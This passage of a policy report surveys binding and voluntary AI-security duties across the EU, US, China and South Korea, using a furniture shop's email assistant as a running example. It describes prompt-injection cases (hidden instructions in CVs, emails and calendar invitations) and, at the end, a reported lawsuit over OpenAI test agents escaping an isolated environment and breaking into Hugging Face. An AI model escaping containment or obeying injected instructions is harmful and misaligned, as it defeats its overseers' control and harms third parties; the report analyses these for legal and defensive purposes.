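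These companies were among the most closely watched technology companies in the world, and they made their promises publicly to a government. If many of them published little evidence of compliance, a furniture shop that decides to follow a code without announcing it is unlikely to publish more. But the study measured disclosure, mostly by companies that build models, so it doesn't show how many deployers restrict their assistants' permissions or test them for prompt injection.

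### What auditors found in the standards themselves

A company can follow a standard completely and still be insecure if the standard is poorly written. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a line-by-line audit of three voluntary documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a risk toolkit from the UK's data-protection regulator, and the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers looked for recommendations that could compromise security if an organisation carried them out exactly as written. Four industry experts then checked some of the findings.

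The researchers found 136 concerns, 78 of them in NIST's framework. They traced 32 of the 78 to processes that lacked necessary detail, 20 to ambiguous wording, 16 to weaknesses in protecting data and 10 to unenforceable controls. For example, NIST refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, so two companies could get the same test result and reach opposite conclusions about whether to deploy a system.

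The paper claims that NIST's framework leaves 69% of identified risks unaddressed. By the paper's own formula, this is the share of the concerns the researchers found that they also rated as high or extremely high risk, not the share of all AI risks that a company following the framework still faces. The figure is also unreliable, because another passage gives 56% and the published counts give 63% (49 out of 78). The same calculation gives 63% for the British toolkit and 61% for the EU list, instead of the reported 80% and 75%, so the three documents differ very little on this measure.

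Judging these documents purely as security standards is also unfair, because the British toolkit was written to protect personal data and the EU list to promote trustworthy AI. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that many organisations use such documents as security guides anyway.

Standards backed by penalties have similar flaws. *Compliance Cautions* describes an earlier audit in which Stevens and colleagues found 148 issues in US standards for federal tax data, payment cards and the electric grid. Experts who worked with the standards checked 49 of these issues. They confirmed 36, considered 10 plausible and rejected three. The AI researchers adapted the method used in this audit.

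| Standard | Issues found | Rated high or extremely high risk | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI framework | 78 | 63% | None |
| British AI toolkit | 30 | 63% | None |
| EU assessment list | 28 | 61% | None |
| Federal tax data | 81 | 19% | Loss of access to the data |
| Payment cards | 46 | 17% | $5,000 to $100,000 a month |
| Electric grid | 21 | 24% | Up to $1 million a day |

Mandatory standards can be vague too. The electricity standard requires some protections only "when feasible", and the tax standard requires a review after a "significant change" without defining one. The AI documents have a much larger share of serious issues, which could mean that the prospect of penalties leads to more careful drafting of mandatory standards. But different teams rated the two sets of documents, and such ratings are subjective. In the earlier audit, for example, the researchers thought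 problems with the tax and electricity standards were more likely to occur than the experts did.

The experts' answers also varied between standards. They confirmed 17 of the 20 issues they checked in the tax standard and 18 of 20 in the card standard, but only one of nine in the electricity standard. The electricity standard may really be better, since it belongs to a larger set of rules that cover some of its gaps. However, the expert who checked it had helped write many of those rules.

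Penalties can make a flawed provision more harmful because organizations have to obey it. The tax standard required regular password changes, an outdated practice that encourages people to write passwords down, and even an agency that knew this had to comply. Under the payment-card standard, companies that chose to use automated monitoring faced an extra audit check that companies without it avoided. A voluntary code avoids both problems because a company can skip a bad provision and adopt a better control.

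Binding rules can also have weak penalties. An agency that broke the tax-data rules faced no fine. It could lose access to the data, but the rules as written let it apply for a six-month waiver and renew it indefinitely. By contrast, the electricity regulator fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 violations.

### US policy in 2026

US federal policy on AI in 2026 relied heavily on measures the government called voluntary. An executive order in June proposed a voluntary framework under which AI companies would let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out a licensing requirement.

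Events that month made the framework look less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6 after the government asked it to. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concluded that the government was in practice running a licensing system.

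A company that sees a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the framework is called. The White House commitments of 2023 provided a much weaker incentive, because a company that broke its promise risked little more than criticism. But an informal system can change with each request, while licensing usually comes with published criteria and a way to appeal, which help a company work out what it has to do.

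The framework covers providers and their most powerful models. It does not require deployers to limit an assistant's permissions, keep logs or test for prompt injection. It can still affect deployers, because a company that had built its customer service on one of the withdrawn models would have needed a replacement at once. The European standard's provision on recovery plans would have helped, since a company with a plan for restoring its service after an attack could use much of it when its provider withdrew a model.

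## Binding security duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires protection against data poisoning, adversarial examples and similar attacks, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. As of December 2026, this requirement does not yet apply. An amendment that came into force six days before the original deadline postponed it until 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a European deployer's binding security duties come mostly from data-protection law and general cybersecurity rules.

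### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act classes some systems as high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as surgical robots, and others because of how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples of high-risk uses. Annex III of the Act contains the full list of these uses.

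Annex III does not list the furniture shop's email assistant, though if the shop opened a branch in Ireland and bought software there to rank job applicants, that software would be listed. The list is based on the harm a system could do to people's health, safety or rights, which is a poor measure of how easily somebody can attack it. The email assistant reads messages from strangers, searches the order database and issues refunds, yet the duty would not cover it even after 2027. Annex III also leaves out software that detects financial fraud, although criminals have an obvious reason to attack it.

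Providers partly classify their own systems. If a provider concludes that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, perhaps because it only does a narrow clerical task, the system is exempt from the high-risk rules. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, kept the registration requirement but simplified the entry. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so the CV ranker would remain high-risk.

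### The attacks that Article 15 names

Under *Article 15* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must withstand attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Its protection must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". "Where appropriate", the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

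The list does not mention prompt injection, but the duty probably covers it. In David C's example, an applicant's CV contains a hidden line instructing the model to approve it, which is arguably an input designed to cause a mistake. It is less certain that the duty covers jailbreaks, because the article refers to "unauthorised third parties", and a recruiter who jailbreaks the ranker to get other applicants' details may be an authorised user.

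The article deals with accidental errors and faults in a separate paragraph on robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both accidents and attacks. A provider could therefore test the ranker on blurred scans and truthfully call it robust in the Act's sense without knowing how it handles a deliberately altered CV.

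### Who checks compliance

A provider must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system. For most listed uses, including CV sorting, *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, lets the provider do this alone. Under *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies its design and development process.

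The rule is stricter for biometric systems, whose providers can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or any common specifications the Commission has issued. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority, must do the assessment. An AI system in a regulated product goes through that product's existing assessment procedure, with the AI requirements added.

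A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Reassessment matters for security because a new version of a model can resist one attack better and another worse. If a provider replaces the model in its CV-ranking system every few months, both the provider and its customers will want to know which replacements are substantial.

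### How a standard makes "appropriate" testable

Two providers could disagree in good faith about what level of security is appropriate for a system that ranks CVs. A harmonised standard is supposed to settle much of this. The planned standard for Article 15's security duty is *prEN 18282*, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC released as a draft in May 2026. Unlike ETSI EN 304 223, it is meant to give companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

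The draft takes a provider through a series of steps. The examples in the table show how they might apply to the CV ranker.

| Step in the draft | Example for a CV ranker |
|---|---|
| Describe the circumstances of use | Strangers upload files, and the ranking affects who gets an interview |
| Identify vulnerabilities | The model reads its instructions and the CV as one text |
| Identify threats | Applicants hide instructions in white text |
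| Decide which risks are relevant | One false interview is minor, but a leak of all CVs is serious |
| Choose measures | Strip hidden text, flag suspicious CVs, and give the model access to one CV at a time |
| Test against acceptance criteria | Testers try to push a weak CV to the top |
| Document the results | Tell deployers about the remaining risks |

The draft's section on measures applies Article 15's five verbs to each class of attack. For data poisoning, for example, it has separate clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. An inspector can check these clauses one by one, but cannot check the word "appropriate" that way. The draft also fills the gap in Article 15's list by defining direct and indirect prompt injection, and it has a clause on threats to generative models.

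Much of the standard's effect will depend on its testing clauses, which require assumptions about what the attacker knows. The defence Spotlighting, for example, stopped nearly all attacks from a fixed list but almost none of those designed to beat it. If the standard lets a provider assume an attacker who knows nothing about the defence, a system could pass the tests and still be easy to attack.

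The draft acknowledges that nobody can eliminate all the risks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the documentation. This avoids requiring defences that don't exist, but a careless provider could claim that a measure was unattainable when it was only difficult. The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. The leaked key that led to the October attack on LiteLLM would therefore be outside its scope, although stolen credentials have caused far more documented harm than poisoned training data.

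### What deployers of high-risk systems will have to do

*Article 26* would require the shop's Irish branch, as the CV ranker's deployer, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to a competent person with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the branch had reason to think that following the instructions could endanger people's health, safety or rights, it would have to stop using the ranker and inform the provider and the national authority.

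Article 26 contains no separate duty to restrict the ranker's permissions or test it for prompt injection. The provider can make such measures binding by putting them in the instructions. If the instructions forbid a connection to the company's mail server, a deployer that connects it anyway breaks the law. A provider can rule out dangerous configurations this way with little effort, but it could also shift work onto customers, for instance by telling them to read every CV for hidden text.

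A deployer can become a provider without intending to. If the branch used a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants, it would be giving the assistant a high-risk purpose and would take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15. Under the amendment, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do that.

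The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools or other components, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, so the duty would probably not apply to the free version of a package such as LiteLLM.

### Serious incidents

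When a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under *Article 73*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if somebody has died, or within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report at first. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

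The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A leak of every applicant's CV might qualify as a breach of rights. A single hidden instruction that gets one applicant an interview probably would not, nor would a vulnerability that a researcher found before anyone exploited it. The reports will therefore be a poor count of successful attacks, even if every provider obeys the rule.

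The reporting duty was due to apply from August 2026, and the Commission published a draft template for it in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The duty has no practical effect yet because, according to a working paper from the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

### Supervision and fines

National authorities will supervise most deployers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole responsibility where the same company or group developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If the CV ranker's maker rented its model from an unrelated company, a national authority would supervise both the maker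 and the shop's branch.

The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office the power to inspect a company's premises, order access to an AI system and require the company to preserve documents. If the company refuses, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Office must also publish its decisions on breaches, with the company's name and any penalty, which gives customers information that self-assessment does not.

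Under Article 99, the maximum fine for most breaches, including breaches of the deployer's duties, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to a guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev. Large companies face the higher amount, and small and medium-sized companies the lower. The amendment extended the lower amount to somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million, while a shop with a turnover of €2 million could pay up to €60,000. Supplying false information to the authorities has a lower ceiling of €7.5 million or 1%.

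### The 2026 delay

The high-risk rules were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and a year later to AI in regulated products. The Commission had asked for harmonised standards by April 2025, but the work ran late. The draft security standard was due to go out for consultation in August 2025 but did not go out until May 2026. By October 2026, only one of the requested standards, on quality management, seems to have been published. The security standard is due to be published on 12 January 2027. Even then, it will create no presumption of compliance until the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

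*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Sources give different adoption dates because the regulation passed through several stages. The European Parliament voted on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the Council's approval on 29 June, and the European Union's legal database dates the signature to 8 July. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

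According to its recitals, the delay is due to late standards and guidance, and to countries that were slow to set up their authorities. This is a reasonable argument for delay, because companies would otherwise have faced fines under a vague duty with no accepted way to show compliance. But it also means that for at least 16 more months, nobody has to protect an AI system that ranks CVs under Article 15.

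For some systems the delay could be much longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The exemption can also discourage improvements. If a provider made its old CV ranker safer by separating instructions from data throughout the software, the redesign would probably count as a significant change and make every high-risk duty apply, whereas adding another filter might not.

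### Security duties for the most capable models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, and it already applies. Its strictest duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

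*Article 55*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, the European Commission (2025) gives a later date of 2 August 2027.

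Protecting model weights is a legal duty in the European Union. In Wang, Huang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, companies scored worst on their promise to do this. Companies must report incidents "without undue delay", and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights.

Providers can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must satisfy the Commission that its own approach is adequate. Following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, and the 2026 amendment repeats this in its recitals.

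The furniture shop benefits only indirectly from Article 55. The article requires tests for large-scale harm, and a provider could pass them with a model that still grants a £50 refund in response to a cleverly worded email. Protecting the model's weights against theft doesn't prevent this attack either, because the attacker needs only the shop's email address.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out lighter duties for all providers of general-purpose models, who must write technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content. The summary may help a deployer choose between models, but it would not identify 250 poisoned comments scattered across the web.

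### Laws that already bind deployers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, and the AI Act does not change it. Any organisation that handles personal data must protect it with measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. If instructions hidden in an email made the shop's assistant reveal European customers' addresses, the data-protection authority could ask why the assistant had access to every order. An organisation that fails to secure the data can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the maximum is not reduced for small companies.

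The GDPR as adopted gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach to the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. The GDPR protects people's data, so it would not apply to an injection that only produced a false refund.

NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important sectors, including energy, health, transport and digital services. It mostly covers organisations with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover. They must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. EU countries had to apply it through national laws from 18 October 2024, but many were late. The directive covers a medium-sized courier but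 probably not a furniture shop that sells its own goods. If the courier's AI agent exchanges messages with the shop's assistant, the courier may have a legal duty to secure its agent when the shop has no such duty for its assistant.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has imposed stricter rules on financial companies since 17 January 2025. A bank must test its systems, report major incidents and keep a register of its technology suppliers. If it rents a language model for an important function, the contract must give it the right to inspect and audit the supplier. A company outside finance, such as a furniture shop, would have to negotiate for these rights and would probably fail. A provider that refuses them to a bank loses the business of that bank and its competitors, because the same rule applies to them all.

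The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents from 11 September 2026, with an early warning within 24 hours. They must also inform affected users. From 11 December 2027, they will have to design products securely, list their software components, provide security updates and publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. Piao and colleagues found that many AI vendors had no reporting channel, so requiring a disclosure policy could change practice considerably.

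The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM came six weeks after the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began. The duty covers incidents involving malicious code in a product, but whether it applied to LiteLLM depends on whether the company supplied the package commercially in the EU. The law often will not cover a model that customers reach only over the internet, because it applies to products and the remote services they need to work. A high-risk AI system that is covered and meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will also satisfy those in Article 15 of the AI Act.

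| Applies from | Rule | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data |
| 18 October 2024 | NIS2, through national laws | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors |
| 17 January 2025 | DORA | Financial companies |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of new models with systemic risk |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers |
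| 2 August 2027 | AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, Articles 15 and 26 | Providers and deployers of systems with Annex III uses |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act, design | Manufacturers |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act, Articles 15 and 26 | Providers and deployers of AI in regulated products |

### Objections to the AI Act's approach

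Critics complain that companies cannot plan around words such as "appropriate". Defenders answer that standards and guidance can supply the detail without locking outdated defences into law. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it was still preparing guidelines on which systems are high-risk and what providers and deployers must do. The defenders' argument will be much stronger once those guidelines exist.

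One objection to relying on standards is that unelected technical committees decide how much risk is acceptable, and large companies can spare more experts for them than small ones can. Companies also have to buy prEN 18282 to read all of it. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, which weakens the case for charging. Supporters point out that legislators lack the expertise to write test procedures, that the draft went through a consultation, and that companies may comply in another way. A small provider may find that too expensive, since it would have to justify every choice itself.

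When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of compliance for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000. The provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 to check compliance, a total of 5% to 9% of the price. Deployers would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These estimates cover all the high-risk requirements, not only security.

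They also assume that a provider already has a suitable quality management system. A study for the Commission estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000, more than the price of the average system. A provider with 1,000 customers could spread this cost at a few hundred euros per customer, but a company that builds one system for one client could not. The 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies use simpler documentation and meet parts of the quality-management duty in a simplified way.

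The most serious security criticism concerns self-assessment. Buyers already struggle to tell secure AI products from insecure ones, and a declaration that every seller makes about itself does little to help. Defenders of self-assessment usually reply that there are too few qualified outside assessors, that providers know their systems best, and that authorities can inspect the systems later. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses if self-assessment works badly.

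Fines alone would persuade small deployers to comply only if inspections were fairly common. A shop with a turnover of €2 million faces a maximum fine of €60,000. If authorities inspected 1% of such shops each year and always imposed the maximum, a shop that ignored its duties would pay an average of €600 a year in fines, far less than the €5,000 to €8,000 that oversight costs. Complying would be cheaper only if the yearly chance of inspection exceeded roughly 8% to 13%.

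## Binding duties in other countries, and liability after an attack

The United States has no general law on AI security, but many American companies that use AI still have binding security duties. A bank or a hospital must protect an AI system under the same rules as its other computers. The furniture shop would have fewer duties if it opened an American branch, though the Federal Trade Commission could still act against it for unfair or deceptive practices. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham, that poor data security can count as such a practice.

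### New York's rules for financial companies

New York's Department of Financial Services enforces a cybersecurity regulation known as Part 500. According to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry Letter* (2024), the regulation covers anyone who needs a licence or similar authorisation under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. A shop doesn't need such a licence to sell sofas, but Part 500 would apply if it obtained one to lend customers the money to buy a sofa.

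ComplianceForge's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 Compliance* lists controls that include limits on access privileges, audit trails and a yearly penetration test, in which testers attack the company's systems with its consent. Limits on access suit an AI assistant as well as an employee. The yearly test is less certain to help, because the requirement doesn't make testers try a prompt injection.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2022 workshop of security and legal experts recommended that US agencies explain how AI fits into their existing rules. New York's regulator explained how AI fits into its own rules in an October 2024 letter. The letter described two risks from attackers who use AI and two from a company's own use of it: the sensitive data that AI tools collect and the dependence on vendors. It advised companies to include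 AI in their risk assessments and to watch for unusual activity from their AI applications.

Two more letters followed in May 2026, mostly about attackers who use powerful models to find software flaws. They recommend faster repairs, human checks on AI-written code and closer oversight of suppliers. The regulator wrote that its guidance creates no new legal requirements, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) warns that the regulator tends to follow such letters with targeted enforcement. A bank could ignore the advice without breaking a rule, but it might then struggle to defend the risk assessment that Part 500 requires.

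Part 500 does not apply directly to a company that only supplies a bank with a model. *Section 500.11* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations requires the bank to set minimum security practices for its suppliers, check those suppliers, and have guidelines on matters such as breach notices and warranties. Small banks may lack the bargaining power to do this. *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) cites a survey which found that only 58% of community and midsize banks had the right to audit their IT provider.

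These duties may also favour the largest suppliers, which can answer a bank's questionnaire most easily. *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the regulator asked companies to identify where several critical functions depend on one provider. A bank could carry out every required check on a supplier and still become too dependent on it by using it for everything.

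Other states may now examine banks' AI more closely. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Federal banking agencies, by contrast, have left agentic AI out of their guidance.

### Patient data

The Security Rule under the US health-privacy law HIPAA covers healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It therefore applies to a hospital that deploys an AI system, and to the system's vendor if the vendor processes patient records. Some of the rule's controls are "required" and others are "addressable". A hospital can replace an addressable control with an equivalent, or omit it if it is unreasonable in the hospital's circumstances, but must document why.

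A rule proposed by the health department (HHS) in January 2025, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*, would end this distinction. JD Supra's *AI Meets HIPAA Security* explains that organisations would have to list the AI technologies that touch patient data, and that the department considers patient data in training sets to be covered. Organisations would also need written confirmation from their vendors at least once a year that certain safeguards are in place, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*.

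The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations joined a letter asking the department to withdraw it because of the cost and the short deadlines. The department has since moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine expect only the less controversial parts to survive (*HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). The existing rule stays in force meanwhile, so hospitals still have a flexible duty.

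Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself. In 2009 Congress gave the Department of Health and Human Services three years to write a rule for sharing penalties with the people harmed. The department now plans to propose one in November 2027.

### Frontier-model laws and defence contracts

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each breach. Each developer writes its own framework, but breaking it is an offence. By contrast, most companies published nothing about protecting weights under the White House commitments.

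New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Amendments put the Department of Financial Services in charge of enforcing it, including against developers that Part 500 does not cover. Neither state's law requires the furniture shop to do anything. The shop may learn from a published framework how its provider guards the model, but not whether the model will follow instructions in a malicious email.

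Defence contracts can impose security duties on both developers and deployers of AI. Contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information must meet a NIST security standard, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass these duties on to subcontractors. If a contractor puts this information into a model hosted by a cloud service, the service must meet a federal security baseline. In the defence act for 2026, Congress also told the Pentagon to develop security requirements specifically for AI, including protection against data poisoning. A company can avoid these duties by not selling to the Pentagon, but a supplier that depends on military orders has little choice.

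### China's tests and South Korea's

China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public and exempt companies that use the technology only internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The provider tests the service itself or hires an outside body, then submits the results to the provincial cyberspace office for review.

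A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, turns the assessment into numbers:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
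| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The national standard is formally a recommendation, but providers can't easily ignore it because they need to pass the assessment to launch a service. The tests are much more specific than the EU's requirement of "appropriate" security, but they mostly concern forbidden content, including political content, and a fixed set of questions gives little idea of what an adaptive attacker could achieve. A model could pass while giving unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 test questions. Under the standard, providers should also monitor inputs for attacks and separate the training environment from the live service.

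In China, a deployer that offers the public an assistant built on someone else's model must choose a model already registered with the authorities and complete a simpler registration of its own. If the furniture shop opened in Shanghai, it would have fewer models to choose from, but the model's provider would already have done most of the testing.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and report the results to the science ministry. Companies that supply AI for "high-impact" uses, such as hiring, lending and healthcare, need a risk-management plan and human oversight. They decide for themselves whether a use is high-impact, though they can ask the ministry to confirm it. The law encourages outside certification but does not require it.

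The Korean duties cover companies that offer AI products or services, including those that build on another company's model. A business that only uses a finished product generally counts as a user and has no such duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large company, the publicity from a ministry order would probably matter more than the fine.

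### Negligence and the standard of care

Even if no rule requires a particular security control, an injured person may be able to sue. In a negligence case, the claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

An American judge, Learned Hand, expressed reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

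B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance of the accident it would prevent and L the resulting loss. Courts rarely calculate this, but many weigh the same factors. If limiting the permissions of the furniture shop's assistant costs £1,000 a year and prevents £10,000 of expected losses, leaving the limits out looks negligent. The formula uses the whole loss, including the customers' share, so a court that applied it perfectly would remove the incentive to underinvest.

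Real courts fall far short of that. If a leak costs 1,000 customers £200 each, but only 50 trace the fraud to the shop and sue successfully, the shop pays £10,000 for £200,000 of harm. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and US federal courts require a concrete injury. The theft of a record alone may not count as one.

European data-protection law is more favourable to claimants. After hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was appropriate, and that a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage. The court also held that the theft alone does not prove the security was inadequate.

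A company can also face a claim over its supplier's breach. In December 2025 a California resident sued OpenAI and the analytics company Mixpanel after hackers obtained users' names, email addresses and other details. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes claims under California law, common-law duties and an implied contract to protect the information. The furniture shop could face a similar claim if a company that analyses its customer data were hacked.

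Judges need some idea of what a careful company would have done, and a voluntary standard can supply one even if no statute mentions the standard. If an attacker emptied the shop's order database, a customer's lawyer could point to ETSI EN 304 223 and ask why nobody had tested the assistant before it went live. The shop could also use the standard in its defence.

A company that follows common practice can still be liable, however. In an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Limits on an AI assistant's permissions could be a similar precaution today. It is harder to call a company careless for failing to eliminate prompt injection, which nobody knows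 how to do. Musser and colleagues expected companies to leave AI systems with known flaws online for this reason and concentrate on reducing the damage.

Some US states have written voluntary standards into their liability law. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Liability relief of this kind can lower security in Lee and colleagues' model.

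### The EU Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale in the European Union after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove carelessness. A court can presume some of these points if the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain.

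A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a calendar invitation, a home assistant follows them and turns on a heater, and the house burns down. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker if a security defect in the assistant contributed to the fire. It can also be liable for failing to supply a security update after the sale. The terms of use cannot exclude this liability.

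Manufacturers can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence will rarely help with prompt injection, which researchers have documented for years. A manufacturer might instead argue that nobody is entitled to expect complete protection from a flaw that no company can remove. Courts have not yet ruled on that argument.

The directive does little for the furniture shop or most of its customers. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the destruction or corruption of private data. The leak of an address is not covered. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its own product is responsible for the result. A deployer can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially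 modifies a product and puts it back on the market.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the incident only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of escape and did not follow its own policies, and reports that the company admitted to losing control of agents during tests more than 80 times.

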